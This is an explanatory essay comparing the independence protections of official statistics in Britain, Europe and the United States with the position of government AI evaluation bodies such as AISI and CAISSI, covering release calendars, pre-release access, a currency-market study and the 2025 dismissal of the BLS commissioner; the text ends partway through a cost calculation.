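# What the independence rules of official statistics imply for government bodies that test AI

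## How official statistics are protected and what government AI evaluators do

Official statistics are figures that a government body produces for public use under published professional rules, such as the inflation rate, the unemployment rate and the census count. Most come from statistical agencies, government bodies whose main work is producing them. Since late 2023, some governments have also set up units to measure artificial intelligence. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. These evaluation bodies run structured tests, called evaluations, of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

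Statistical offices and government AI evaluators both work for a government with a stake in their results. Rising unemployment hurts ministers before an election. A test result can also hurt them if it shows that a model from a company they have courted would help an amateur make a weapon, or that a foreign rival's model is better than they have claimed. Readers cannot check either kind of result themselves. A newspaper would have to interview tens of thousands of households to repeat an unemployment survey. Repeating an AI evaluation would require access to the model before its release and, for some tests, secret knowledge about weapons.

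Long before anyone tested an AI model, statisticians had to earn trust in figures that readers could not check themselves, so they wrote rules for who decides what. Readers can check whether an agency followed those rules by choosing its own methods, publishing on the promised day and keeping ministers away from the draft. Whether AI testers could earn trust the same way depends on what the rules guard against.

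### How a government can interfere

| What a government can do | Protection meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| Change the number | Statisticians alone settle the content, publish their methods and follow an announced policy on revisions |
| Choose the method | The head of the agency decides methods and gives notice of changes |
| Withhold the result | The agency decides what to publish and announces it beforehand |
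| Choose the timing | A release calendar: a public list, fixed in advance, of the dates on which results will appear |
| See the result early | Limits on pre-release access, the permission for named people to see final figures before the public does |
| Punish the people who produced it | Professional criteria for appointment, and a legal list of grounds for dismissal |
| Cut the budget | A separate and visible budget request, and a right to comment on it |

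Several of these protections come under one name, professional independence: the rule that statisticians, not ministers, decide methods, content and time of publication.

Falsifying a figure outright takes accomplices, but it is harder to spot because honest figures also change. A revision corrects a published figure as fuller data arrive, and it differs from tampering because it follows an announced policy. In the United States, the main text on this is *Compilation, Release, and Evaluation of Principal Federal Economic Indicators* (1985), an instruction from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that statisticians know as Directive 3. Agencies may issue routine revisions only on the regular schedule and must fully explain any others, so an unexplained change outside that schedule attracts attention.

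Controlling the statistical method is often more useful to a government than controlling the number, because statisticians can then work honestly and still reach a convenient figure. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce restricted the techniques that its Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis may use to protect people's privacy in published data. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*, the Association of Public Data Users blames the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, a large household survey. Even when such an order isn't aimed at a particular figure, it takes the choice of method away from the people responsible for the result.

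A government can interfere with official statistics without falsifying them, by suppressing them or changing when they are released. In *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, the economist Wolfers (2026) recalls that Stalin's government suppressed the 1937 Soviet census, which had found too few people, and shot the men who ran it. Venezuela's government stopped publishing inflation figures as prices soared. Brazil's government delayed the daily Covid figures until after the evening news during the pandemic, and later removed the running totals from public view.

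A release calendar works against this because officials fix the date before anyone knows the result, and everybody can see if they miss it. Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, expects producers to publish a calendar covering twelve months, announce a specific date and time four weeks ahead where possible, and release their statistics at 9.30 in the morning. If a date has to move, the producer must announce the change promptly and give reasons.

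Early sight of a figure gives a minister time to prepare a rebuttal or to draw attention away from the release with other news. It also gives people time to pressure the statisticians, and traders can profit from seeing economic data early. Under Directive 3, the President receives the figures through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers as soon as they are available. Anyone else with permission gets them at most thirty minutes before release, under conditions that the agency sets. Government employees outside the agency had to wait an hour after release before commenting, until OMB (2024) cut the wait to thirty minutes. The President has the most power over the agency and also the earliest access, so the protection lies mainly in the ban on commenting.

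Money is the hardest item on the list to protect. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association, found that six of the thirteen principal American statistical agencies had lost at least a third of their staff since January 2025. The National Center for Education Statistics fell from about 100 people to 4, then rose to 12. Most of the thirteen still publish regularly; that centre is the exception. The losses came from government-wide cuts, such as buyouts and the dismissal of recent recruits, not from disputes over particular figures. This is partly why a rule against interference offers so little protection here, since a cut made for another stated reason can stop a statistic just as a ban would.

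### The written rules and their legal force

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten principles that the UN's Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Under these principles, agencies should choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", explain their sources, and have the right to comment when others misuse their figures. The resolution is a non-binding norm, and its preamble leaves it to "legal and institutional frameworks" in each country to guarantee the principles.

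Europe went further in two steps. The European Statistical System's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2017), first issued in 2005, describes itself as "a self-regulatory instrument". Its first principle gives the head of each national statistical institute sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. The law must also specify the grounds for removing that person, and these cannot include reasons that compromise professional independence. The code permits privileged early access to releases if the agency limits, justifies, controls and publicises it.

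The second step turned much of that first principle into law. O'Hanlon (2026), a former head of Ireland's statistics office, traces the change in *Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics*. A 2009 European Union regulation defined professional independence but added a large exception by making the definition "without prejudice to" national institutional and budgetary arrangements. A 2015 amendment deleted the exception. It also made the chief statistician's sole responsibility and the code's safeguards on appointment and dismissal legal requirements, and forbade chief statisticians to seek or take instructions from any government. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so these rules bind governments when they produce statistics for European purposes.

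O'Hanlon also reports that national institutes usually keep their releases apart from ministers' statements, but that units producing statistics inside ministries do not always do so. In those units, a line manager with no statistical role may make the statistical decisions. An evaluation body inside a ministry resembles these units more than it does a national institute.

In the United States, Directive 3 covers the most closely watched economic figures, of which Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* counts 36. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (2014) sets out the general duties of statistical agencies, which are to be relevant, timely, credible, accurate and objective, and to keep people's answers confidential. Both directives rest on statutes that let OMB coordinate federal statistics, and they bind agencies as instructions from the White House. The White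 House can rewrite them by notice, as it did with the hour's silence, and Directive 3 lets it grant exceptions.

Congress put the four duties of Directive 1 into a statute that became law in January 2019. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), which statisticians call the Trust Regulation, then set out the detailed rules. It has the force of law and took effect on 10 December 2024. Each of sixteen named statistical agencies decides what it publishes, by what methods and when, and must publish a schedule of its regular releases before each year begins. The department above it, which the regulation calls the parent agency, must let it publish without clearing the content, keep departmental staff from commenting before the release, and present the statistical agency's budget request separately. These rules don't guarantee funding, but they make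 a shortfall visible to OMB in writing.

It is still unclear how well the regulation works. Each department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, checks compliance, and the first reviews may not take place before 10 December 2026. A bad review leads to a report to Congress and a public list of recommendations. The chief statistician, who works inside OMB, follows up on these. Bloomberg Government's *Stuart Levenbach, Trump’s CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026) reported in January that the post had gone to an OMB official whom the President had also nominated to run a consumer finance regulator. Eighteen months after the regulation took effect, Commerce issued its order on privacy methods, which is hard to reconcile with an agency's right to choose its methods.

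NIST is not among the sixteen agencies, so the Trust Regulation does not protect CAISSI. The nearest equivalent is the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), an order that covers scientific work throughout the department. The January 2025 version included a promise that officials would not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. The replacement, dated 19 August 2026, omits that promise, as NPR revealed in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. Wolfers counted ten uses of "inappropriate influence" in the old text and none in the new.

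The Trust Regulation still protects the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, because the new order expressly leaves other regulations in force. The order also still forbids falsification, including omitting results in a way that misrepresents the research. Wolfers therefore goes too far in concluding that the White House may now suppress uncomfortable numbers from these agencies. His worry applies much better to NIST. A NIST scientist who finds that a superior has altered a test result can still cite a written ban. But the order does not plainly forbid a superior from withholding the whole report, and the officer who first judges a complaint reports to the department's own deputy secretary.

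### What an evaluation body does with a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its working methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. It picked models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide. It tested some models already on the market, partly to compare new ones with them, and tested others before release by working with their developers. By contrast, the law can require people and firms to answer surveys from European statistical agencies.

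The tests looked for ways a model could cause serious harm. Some measured whether it could help someone attack computer systems or misuse chemistry and biology. Others measured whether it could act for long periods without human control, or influence what people believe. In a separate group of tests, testers attacked the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, to see how easily they failed.

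AISI had four main techniques, and it used the quicker ones to decide how to use the slower ones. Automated question sets test a model broadly and quickly, and another AI model marks the answers against an expert-written guide. Agent tasks give the model tools and a problem with many steps. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful output from the model. Uplift studies, the slowest technique, compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

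In a hypothetical case that follows AISI's procedure, a developer plans to release a model in five weeks and gives the testers access. In the first few days they run twenty hacking exercises, in each of which the model must get into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The model solves eleven, compared with six for the best earlier model. Such a jump warrants a closer look, so engineers spend the next week or two writing better instructions and tools for the model, and it then solves fourteen. Security specialists then probe it by hand, which can take several more weeks, so the launch date may have passed by the time they finish. The testers write a report that compares the model with earlier models and with human experts. The developer uses the report to decide whether the safeguards need work, and officials use it to prepare for new risks. The public may see a shorter version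 or no report at all.

Eleven and fourteen are both correct results for the same model. They differ because of elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, and AISI admitted that it was a long way from the ceiling a determined attacker could reach. Scores can also come out too high if testers tune a model on the same tasks they later use to grade it, so AISI kept the two sets apart. Whoever decides how long the engineers keep trying has a good deal of control over the score, and could make a model look safer without falsifying anything by stopping the work after the first week.

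AISI warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and thought the science was too young for an evaluator to certify a model as safe. These caveats matter for the same reason as the margins of error and notes on method that accompany a statistic. A minister who quotes an accurate figure, such as "eleven out of twenty", without them is misusing it.

### Where AI testing differs from official statistics

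The timing of evaluations depends on when models are released, and developers choose those dates for commercial reasons and often keep them secret. An agency can easily schedule monthly inflation figures a year ahead, but it is nearly impossible to do the same for tests of models that nobody has announced. For irregular statistics, the Trust Regulation has the agency publish the date as soon as it has set one, but doing this for a test before launch could reveal the developer's plans. AISI also wanted to test again whenever a model gained major new features or outsiders found new ways to use it, which makes the timing even harder to set in advance.

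Government AI evaluators test systems from a few well-known companies. American law defines a statistical purpose as describing groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations that comprise such groups", but an evaluation report is useful only if it identifies the organization. A statistical agency can promise secrecy to each respondent and still publish the total, whereas an evaluation body has no total that would conceal a company's results. Each company stands to gain or lose from the result, may have friends in government, and may have supplied the access used for the test.

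Finally, some evaluation results are dangerous to publish. Statisticians release figures to everyone at the same time because they consider equal access a matter of fairness. But a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards, or of which of its instructions for making a biological weapon were correct, would help people who want to cause harm. An evaluation body therefore has legitimate reasons to withhold some findings, but outsiders who see only that something is missing can't tell whether it was withheld for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

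## Britain: a statistics law, a regulator and the end of early access for ministers

Britain put many of these protections into law in 2007. Before that, its statistical system ran on a framework from 2000 that had no legal force. The framework provided for a code of practice, an advisory Statistics Commission, and a National Statistician with operational independence from ministers. Government departments produced a large share of the figures, as they still do, alongside the central Office for National Statistics (ONS). Many statisticians therefore worked for the ministers whose policies their figures measured.

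People seem to have distrusted what ministers did with the figures more than the figures themselves. According to the fullest history of the dispute, the UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics* (2010), the Statistics Commission reported in 2005 that many people blamed the presentation rather than the data, and that many questioned ministers' right to see statistics first. At the time, ministers and officials could see figures likely to move financial markets 40.5 hours before publication, and other figures up to five working days before. A 2004 review of government communications had found no evidence that anyone abused this access, but concluded that such a long period was unnecessary and that the arrangement was open to "the perception of abuse".

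In September 2006, with a new law already planned, Prime Minister Tony Blair told a trade union conference that the next day's figures would probably show the first fall in unemployment for some months. His office had received the figures the day before. The National Statistician, Karen Dunnell, wrote to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, that the remark "clearly contravened" the code. He replied that he regretted it and that the Prime Minister's office had tightened its procedures.

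### What the 2007 Act created

The Statistics and Registration Service Act became law on 26 July 2007. It set up a Statistics Board, now known as the UK Statistics Authority. The official notes to the Act, HM Treasury's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* (2007), describe the board as a non-ministerial department, meaning it has no minister in charge, that answers directly to Parliament. The monarch appoints its chair. The board has at least six members from outside its staff, including the chair, and only three executives, one of whom is the National Statistician.

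The Authority took over the ONS in April 2008, so it produces statistics and also judges them. To keep the two jobs apart, the Act requires the outside members to appoint a separate Head of Assessment and bars the people who produce the figures from assessing them. The assessment side is now the Office for Statistics Regulation, which covers official statistics from the whole of government, not only the ONS.

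The Authority writes the code of practice and the regulator assesses figures against it. Figures that pass carry a label, originally "National Statistics" and now "accredited official statistics", which the regulator can withdraw if standards slip. Losing the label doesn't stop publication, but it warns readers. If the Authority thinks a department's unlabelled figures need assessment, the minister must say publicly whether the department will comply, and give reasons for any refusal. Most of the Act works like this, by making refusals public and leaving Parliament and the press to react.

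Ministers kept some power over resources through the Minister for the Civil Service, who approves staff numbers and terms of employment. They also kept control of the rules on pre-release access, which section 11 bars the Authority's code from covering.

### Why ministers kept control of early access

The House of Lords amended the bill to give the new board this power too. The government objected, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth until the Lords gave way, which delayed the law by several weeks. Ministers argued that the public expected them to account for new figures at once, and that they needed time to prepare for an overreaction in the markets. Their opponents replied that a 40-hour head start let ministers pick the most flattering way to present the data.

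The UK Statistics Authority later wrote that the government had expected an independent board to be stricter than Whitehall. The Authority wanted the power for itself, so it was not a neutral judge of the government's motives. But a clause that bars the regulator's code from covering just one topic is hard to explain any other way.

In July 2007, while the bill was still in Parliament, ministers lowered their proposed limit on early access from 40.5 hours to 24, without explaining either number. The Authority and the old Statistics Commission wanted a limit of three hours. The Royal Statistical Society, the statisticians' professional body, wanted no early access in principle and at most two hours in practice, for a few key figures.

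### The 2008 Order and its breaches

The *Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* came into force that December and leaves each decision about early access to a "person responsible" for the statistic. For ONS figures, that is the National Statistician. For a department's own figures, it is the minister in charge, who delegates the job to the department's senior statistician.

The person responsible may grant early access only if refusing it would significantly impede a response to the figures around the time of publication, and if the benefit to the public outweighs the damage to public trust. Access is limited to 24 hours, except in exceptional cases, when the reasons for longer access must be published. It must go to as few people as possible, and they must be ministers, heads of departments, others who answer to the public for the policy in question, or people who advise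 them. By the time of release, the person responsible must publish a list of recipients by job title and organisation. The Order has separate provisions for the Bank of England and for journalists.

Recipients may not disclose the figure or hint at the direction of a trend, which would rule out a remark like Blair's. They may point out a typing error but may not use their access to change the content, presentation or timing of the release. Anyone who receives market-sensitive figures must first sign a declaration. Recipients may not use early access for political advantage, except to prepare statements and answers. This is a large exception, because preparing a favourable statement is the most obvious political use of an unpublished figure.

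The best-documented breach happened at the Treasury on 9 May 2014. Dilnot (2014) published the details in *Breach of Pre-Release Access* as chair of the Authority. Thirteen people in the Treasury had permission to see the trade figures early: five ministers, two senior officials, two political advisers, two press officers and two officials who wrote the briefing. The briefing would normally go to a wider list of 421 officials in several departments once the figures were public, but that morning a junior official sent it to them at 8.50, forty minutes before publication. Colleagues noticed at 9.05 and recalled the email at 9.13. They also warned everyone on the list that trading on the figures could be a crime.

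Neither the Treasury nor the ONS found any sign that anyone had used the information. The Treasury sensibly changed its procedure so that the person sending the later briefing could no longer see the figures beforehand, and nobody would enter the recipients' addresses until after the release time. But even without mistakes, many people saw figures early. Full Fact's *421 officials wrongly given early access to trade figures* (2014) put the usual number at 53 for trade, 47 for gross domestic product (GDP) and as many as 103 for employment.

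The Treasury had a similar accident in 2011, when it sent inflation figures to around 400 people 17 hours early, as ForexLive reported. Dilnot's predecessor, Michael Scholar, asked the Chancellor, George Osborne, why even the usual 50 or more people needed the figures a day before Parliament, and reminded him that his party had taken a different view in opposition. City AM's *UK Statistics Authority blasts market-moving data leak* describes another case, in which someone who had no permission to see jobs figures shared them through a social media network, and they reached up to 300 people at the Department for Work and Pensions.

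### The argument over 24 hours

The government set out its case in the Cabinet Office's *Review of pre-release access to official statistics*, published in 2010 after the new rules had run for a year. The average number of recipients had fallen by 22 per cent. The time allowed had also fallen, so total early access, measured in people multiplied by hours, was down to a sixth of its old level. The reviewers found no evidence of abuse and blamed most breaches on mistakes or ignorance of the rules. They doubted that further limits would make the public think official statistics more independent. They also argued that an immediate response from ministers helped people hold the government to account.

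The evidence for this was weaker than it sounds. The reviewers mainly asked private secretaries, press officers, officials on the access lists and departmental statisticians how the rules were working, and people who had leaked a figure were unlikely to say so. One of the review's findings also weakened its own case. Ministers had defended early access in 2006 partly because they might need to announce a policy straight after a release, but departments told the reviewers that they no longer tried to time announcements this way. Government had coped when early access was cut from five days to one, which suggests that it might have coped with less than a day.

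Some government statisticians also wanted to keep early access. They advised ministers as well as producing figures, and feared that without it they alone would be left out when the department prepared its response. The UK Statistics Authority took this seriously but thought the reasoning circular. Ministers needed the figures early because they issued statements at the moment of release, which they did because they had early access. Governments respond to financial crises and terrorist attacks without a day's notice. A statistician usually knows roughly what the next figure will show, and can advise on the subject without revealing the number.

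The Authority worried less about ministers changing figures than about officials pressing statisticians to change the accompanying text. Officials might question the order of the tables, the year chosen for comparison, or whether a rise was a trend or a fluctuation. A statistician whose promotion depended on these colleagues could easily give way on something small, and would then find it harder to refuse the next time. The Authority admitted that there was little tangible evidence of how often this happened, and that there probably never would be. It also pointed out that Sweden, Finland and Denmark allowed no early access and had high trust in their statistics. That is suggestive at best, because people there may simply trust their governments more.

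The Authority recommended a maximum of three hours' early access, and an hour's gap between release and ministers' comments, as in the United States. The government kept its 24-hour limit. A House of Commons committee later sided with the Authority. It asked the government to pass a law giving the Authority control of the rules on early access, according to Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics*. Section 11 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* still keeps those rules out of the Authority's code.

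### How early access to ONS figures ended

The change needed no new law, because the Order set out who could grant early access and on what conditions but didn't oblige anyone to grant it. For ONS figures, the decision belonged to the National Statistician, by then John Pullinger.

He had told the Authority's board in December 2016 that more and more people were getting early access and that this was damaging trust. In March 2017 he shortened the lists and the period of access. Around the same time, PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics* described an analysis by the economist Alexander Kurov of 207 British releases from 2011 to 2016. Analysts' expectations were wrong for 172 of them, and in 59.7 per cent of those cases the markets had moved in the direction of the result before its release. Random movements would match the result about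 half the time, so the excess was noticeable but not enormous. Then 114 academics and other experts signed a letter to *The Times*.

On 15 June, Pullinger (2017) announced in *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS* that he had decided to stop early access altogether from 1 July. He explained, in the Order's terms, that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit to the public. The Authority's chair welcomed the decision the same day in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017*, writing that the existence of early access "undermines trust in our official statistics system" (Norgrove, 2017).

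Pullinger still allowed exceptions for particular people and releases, provided that the exceptions were public. The ONS publishes a log of them, and the most recent entry, from March 2026, covers early access to labour market figures for the Bank of England. Most entries concern the Bank or the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, but some cover political subjects such as crime and migration.

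The decision was also limited to the ONS. Departments, including the science ministry that houses the AI Security Institute, still apply the 2008 Order to their own statistics. According to HM Treasury's *Official Statistics*, ministers lost early access to the public finance figures, for which the ONS controls access, but the Chancellor is still on an early-access list for the Treasury's own figures. The list in *Pre-release access to the UK security export statistics 2024* includes a minister at the Department for Business and Trade. Ministers have therefore kept early access to the figures that their own staff produce, where the Authority's worry about quiet pressure on the text applies most.

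### What currency traders seem to have known

The sudden end of early access gave economists an unusual chance to study its effects. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, compared currency trading before and after the change. They studied ten regular British announcements from January 2012 to December 2019. Five came from the ONS: consumer prices, GDP, industrial production, producer prices and retail sales. One, on mortgage approvals, came from the Bank of England, which ended early access in the same month as the ONS. The other four were private series that no official had ever received early: two house price indices, and two surveys of purchasing managers, in manufacturing and construction.

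Markets react only to the part of an announcement that they did not expect, so the economists calculated a "surprise" for each release:

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of these differences for the series

The forecasts came from professional forecasters surveyed by the news agency Bloomberg. If they expected retail sales to grow by 0.2 per cent, the ONS reported 0.8 per cent, and the standard deviation was 0.6 points, the surprise would be +1. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all ten series on one scale.

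The economists then followed the price of pound-dollar futures, which are contracts to exchange the two currencies later at a price fixed now. They measured how far the price moved for each unit of surprise, in five-minute steps from 90 minutes before a release to five minutes after it. They ended the "before" period five seconds early so that an accidental early release would not count. If nobody has advance knowledge, price movements before the release should be unrelated to the surprise, because the surprise is what the forecasters failed to foresee. If the pound regularly rises before good surprises and falls before bad ones, that suggests some traders know more than the forecasters.

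Six of the ten announcements moved the market, two of them private surveys of purchasing managers and four of them ONS releases. Before July 2017, the market drifted in the right direction ahead of three of the four ONS releases (consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales). Averaged across the four, the drift became statistically clear about 30 minutes before release. For retail sales, a surprise of +1 raised the pound by about 22 basis points, or hundredths of a per cent, and about 10 of those came before the figures were public. The early part of the move ranged from 30 per cent of the total for industrial production to 50 per cent for consumer prices, and averaged 42 per cent. There was no drift before the two private surveys.

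Of the four, only GDP showed no significant drift, even though its access list had grown from about 10 people in 2009 to around 50 by 2015. The drift therefore did not simply depend on the number of recipients.

The drift also appeared late, even though officials had the figures for a whole day. Kurov and colleagues argue that a trader with inside knowledge does best to wait, because buying pounds a day early means a day's exposure to unrelated news, and because trading picks up shortly before 9.30, which makes a large order easier to hide. Their argument makes a leak plausible but doesn't prove one, since somebody who had forecast the figure well would have the same reasons to wait.

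The stronger evidence comes from the period after 1 July 2017. For the four ONS series taken together, the drift shrank by about 94 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The reaction at the moment of release grew by 32 per cent. Prices also took longer to adjust, with more of the movement coming between one and five seconds after release. Information that had previously moved the price before release now seemed to move it when the figures were announced.

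The economists tested other explanations and found that the Brexit referendum of June 2016 made no significant difference to the pattern. The pound-dollar market had not become more sensitive to economic news in general either. Its reaction to American announcements fell by about 60 per cent after July 2017, and its reaction to the two private British surveys also fell.

These comparisons help more with the larger reaction at release than with the missing drift. Neither the private surveys nor the American announcements had shown a drift in this market, so they can't be used to check whether the drift in the ONS figures would have faded anyway. The finding about drift rests on comparing the same series before and after a single date. Each series also had only about 30 releases after the change, too few to analyse separately, so the 94 per cent is a pooled result and weak evidence about any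 one series.

The design also can't identify who was trading or where they got their information. Some traders might have forecast the figures unusually well or bought private data, such as satellite images. Kurov and colleagues reply that there was no reason for either advantage to disappear when officials lost early access. I find no better explanation in the data than a leak.

The ONS kept briefing reporters in a locked room until March 2020, well after the drift had disappeared, so journalists are an unlikely source. The study supports the view that when dozens of people hold a valuable number for a day, some of the information probably leaks, even if all of them have signed a declaration. This evidence does not show whether ministers influenced the figures.

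### An independent office with unreliable jobs figures

By the time Kurov and colleagues published, the ONS had about as much protection from ministers as a statistical office can expect, but its most important survey was failing. The Labour Force Survey asks households about their work and supplies Britain's unemployment rate. By the autumn of 2023, fewer than one in five of the households approached were taking part. A small sample makes the results volatile, and the people who still answer may differ from those who don't. That October the ONS replaced the survey's scheduled estimates with experimental ones based on tax and benefit records. The survey's estimates also lost their accreditation, and returned in 2024 labelled "official statistics in development".

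In April 2025 the Authority and the Cabinet Office commissioned a review of the ONS from Robert Devereux, a former head of two government departments. The National Statistician, Ian Diamond, retired through ill health while the review was under way. *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* credited Diamond with extraordinary work during the pandemic, including a national survey of Covid infections, but traced most of the problems with the core economic figures to the ONS's own performance. The BBC's *UK's data agency has 'deep seated' issues, review finds* reported that Devereux found "inadequacies" in how the ONS planned and made decisions.

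As the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS* summarises it, one cause was that the ONS's leaders were keen on new methods and on being relevant to political debate, and less exciting work became a lower priority as a side effect. Professional independence had left these choices largely to the ONS. The rule kept ministers away from the figures, but it could not ensure that statisticians put enough effort into getting people to answer a survey. An AI evaluation body could fail in the same way if it were free to choose its own tests and let the important ones go out of date.

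The ONS accepted the criticism and acknowledged that key economic statistics "have not met users' expectations on quality and trustworthiness", according to Research Live's *Operational and governance reforms needed at ONS, says review*. One person had been both National Statistician and the official in charge of running the ONS. As the main remedy, the government and the Authority agreed to split the jobs, as Dunton (2025) reported in *Devereux review highlights ‘deep seated issues’ at ONS*. For the longer term, Devereux (2025), in *Devereux Review of the Office for National Statistics performance and culture*, was attracted to making the National Statistician chair of the Authority, with someone else leading the ONS. That might require a change in the law.

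There is no evidence that a minister tampered with the jobs figures or caused the fall in responses. But Diamond told a parliamentary committee that Treasury officials had instructed him in April to "rein in and only produce economic statistics", according to a summary of the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Letter to Lord Livermore, Financial Secretary to the Treasury* (2025). This is one man's account, and the committee was writing to ask the Treasury how it decided on funding. If he is right, officials who controlled the money were trying to decide which subjects the ONS, an independent office, should measure. The instruction can't explain the survey's collapse, which happened well before it.

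The figures have still not fully recovered. In November 2026 the ONS put unemployment at 4.6 per cent for July to September, but cautioned that changes to the survey made short-term movements less certain (EconoTimes, *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September*, 2026).

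## United States: a commissioner dismissed over jobs figures

In 2025 the US President dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the part of the Department of Labor that publishes the monthly figures for jobs, unemployment and inflation. On the morning of Friday 1 August, the BLS had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for the previous two months by a total of 258,000, from 144,000 new jobs to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June.

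By about half past two that afternoon, news was spreading that President Trump had dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the BLS. She had worked for the federal government for 20 years. Joe Biden had nominated her, and the Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 for a four-year term. Trump wrote on social media that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad. He offered no evidence. That same day, Stephen Miran, chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, treated the figures as real and attributed them partly to uncertainty over tariffs and the budget.

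Trump did not need to give a reason for the dismissal. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) quotes the 1884 law that created the post, under which the commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed". The Trust Regulation, in force for almost eight months by then, gave the BLS control of its methods and releases, but a regulation can't override a statute that lets the President remove the agency's head. European law, by contrast, limits the grounds for removing a chief statistician.

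That left publicity as the main protection. The American Statistical Association found 86 news outlets that covered the dismissal within four days. It found only about eight articles on the 2005 removal of Larry Greenfeld, director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics. His was a clearer case of interference with a result, because he had refused to alter a summary of a survey of traffic stops to suit political appointees. Jobs figures move markets, so journalists already followed them closely. If the head of an agency with a smaller audience were dismissed, hardly anyone might notice.

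### How payroll estimates change

Each month the BLS asks about 120,000 businesses and public bodies how many people they had on the payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. It publishes a first estimate about three weeks later, before many employers have replied. It revises that estimate in each of the next two monthly reports, as late replies come in and it recalculates the adjustment for seasonal patterns such as school holidays. Once a year it checks the survey against the records that nearly all employers must file for unemployment insurance, and corrects its estimate of total employment to match.

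The survey misses businesses that have just opened, so the BLS estimates their jobs from past patterns. When the economy slows, this can make the first estimates too high for several months in a row.

Small errors also look large because the headline figure is the monthly change in payroll jobs, which is a small difference between two totals of about 160 million. The August revision lowered the total for June by only about 0.16 per cent, but it cut the measured growth over May and June from 291,000 jobs to 33,000, a fall of 89 per cent.

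The commissioner has no role in producing these estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before publication, according to the American Statistical Association. Anyone who wanted to fake a monthly figure would need help from the career staff who process the replies, and the annual comparison with the insurance records could still expose the fake. Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, and the economist Michael Strain also argue in EconoFact's *The Cost of Politicizing Economic Statistics* that rigging the figures is extremely difficult.

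Trump complained that the BLS had overstated job growth by 818,000 in the year to March 2024, and by another 112,000 in August and September of that year. Both numbers come from corrections that the BLS published under Biden, the first in August 2024 and the second on 1 November, four days before the election. These examples weaken his case, because an agency that wanted to help Harris would have had good reason to withhold the corrections.

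### The reasonable part of the complaint

The revisions were large, and the one of 818,000 was the biggest downward revision since 2009. Investors, the Federal Reserve and the White House all act on the first estimate, so they are misled if revisions remove most of the estimated job growth a month or two later, whatever the cause.

Trump also said that the year's revisions had gone "always to the negative". That wasn't quite true, because the BLS had raised its May figure from 139,000 to 144,000 before cutting it. But repeated revisions in one direction are a legitimate worry, since random errors would lead to upward revisions about as often as downward ones. Even honest statisticians can produce such a pattern, because the employers who reply early may differ from those who reply late, or the estimate for new businesses may lag behind the economy.

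The agency's difficulties are partly financial. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are undermining the reliability of BLS data. The institute leans left, but Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, that the shortage goes back through administrations of both parties. In 2025 the BLS collected fewer prices for its consumer inflation figures and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes.

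Removing the commissioner did not make employers reply sooner. A president worried about accuracy could have paid for more staff to chase late replies, or asked an outsider to review the agency, as the British government did with the ONS that same year. Instead, the administration had disbanded the advisory boards that helped the BLS and the Department of Commerce collect and analyze economic data.

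### An estimate of what the dismissal cost

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate the economic damage. They reasoned that businesses use official figures to decide whether to invest and hire, so doubts about the figures make them more hesitant to do either. In a 2018 survey by the National Association for Business Economics, 95 per cent of businesses said that government data were important to the forecasts behind their decisions.

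To measure uncertainty, the economists used a daily index built from American newspapers. It counts the articles that contain terms related to economic policy uncertainty and divides them by the total number of articles. Their calculation had three steps:

1. Rise in uncertainty = average index for 1–7 August − average index for 25–31 July
2. Lost output = rise in uncertainty × the assumed effect of uncertainty on output
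3. Benefit per budget dollar = lost output ÷ the yearly budget of the BLS

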